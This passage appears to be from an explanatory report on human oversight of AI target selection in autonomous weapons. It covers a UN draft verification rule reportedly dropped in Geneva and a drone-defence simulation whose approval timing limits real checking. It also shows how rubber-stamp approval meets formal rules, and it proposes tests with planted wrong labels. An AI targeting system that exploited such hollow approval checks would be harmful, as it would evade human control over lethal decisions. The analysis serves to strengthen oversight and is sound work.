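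Draft United Nations rules on autonomous weapons addressed verification more directly, with a provision that a person should check targets selected by AI before a strike. The United States and Russia had it removed on 4 September 2026, the last day of talks in Geneva, according to RTVI and Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which both rely on the same Washington Post investigation. The draft was only advisory, and even a duty to check leaves open how thorough the check has to be.

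### Approving a label and checking it

A machine can enforce an approval rule perfectly without anyone looking at an image. Borghoff and colleagues simulated two drones and a ground vehicle defending a coast against intruding drones. Their system starts a mission only when it has a confirmed threat and a supervisor's authorisation for that target, both valid at the same time. It never started a mission in 60 runs in which the researchers gave it conflicting evidence, evidence that arrived too far apart in time, or no authorisation.

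The "supervisor" in this simulation was a setting the researchers chose before each run. The results are good evidence that the system obeys a refusal, but they cannot show whether a person would refuse when the software was wrong.

The timing would also limit how carefully a real supervisor could check. A confirmed threat expires after ten seconds unless the sensors confirm it again, so a supervisor who studied the evidence for longer might have nothing left to authorise. The camera evidence can already be about two seconds old when those ten seconds begin. An authorisation lasts 15 seconds and can release a mission against the same target more than once while the sensors keep reconfirming the threat, so one check may have to cover several releases.

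Approval records show little about how well operators check targets. Suppose software proposes 100 targets and labels 90 of them correctly. One operator approves all 100 without opening an image. Another opens every image, catches eight of the ten wrong labels and rejects two of the correct ones. Both satisfy a rule that a person must approve each target, but the first approves ten wrong labels and the second approves two.

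An auditor might notice that the second operator approved 90 targets instead of 100. With better software, this difference would almost disappear, because a careful checker would also approve nearly every target.

A rule requiring operators to open every image would not ensure that they understood what they saw. In the life-support experiments, some students opened all the readings they needed and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. A minimum viewing time has the same weakness, and it would also delay the other drones while the operator viewed images whose labels need little checking.

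Richard and colleagues make the related point that an operator's presence does not establish human oversight. They say that the ability to supervise a system needs testing. They do not assess it themselves, partly because this requires experiments with people, which fell outside the 240 testing practices they reviewed.

A more useful standard would specify what share of errors an operator has to catch. Examiners could insert known wrong labels into a realistic exercise and count how many the operator accepts. An operator would have to catch all 29 errors in a test of 29, or at least 45 in a test of 46, to show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90% of such errors. This assumes that the errors are independent and equally hard to spot.

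The exercise would need the same number of drones and the same time limits as the real mission, because an operator who catches every error from one drone may miss many when supervising eight. As in the test after training, examiners would also have to count unnecessary checks. The directive already requires the services to certify that operators are trained, so they could add such a test without changing the directive's wording.
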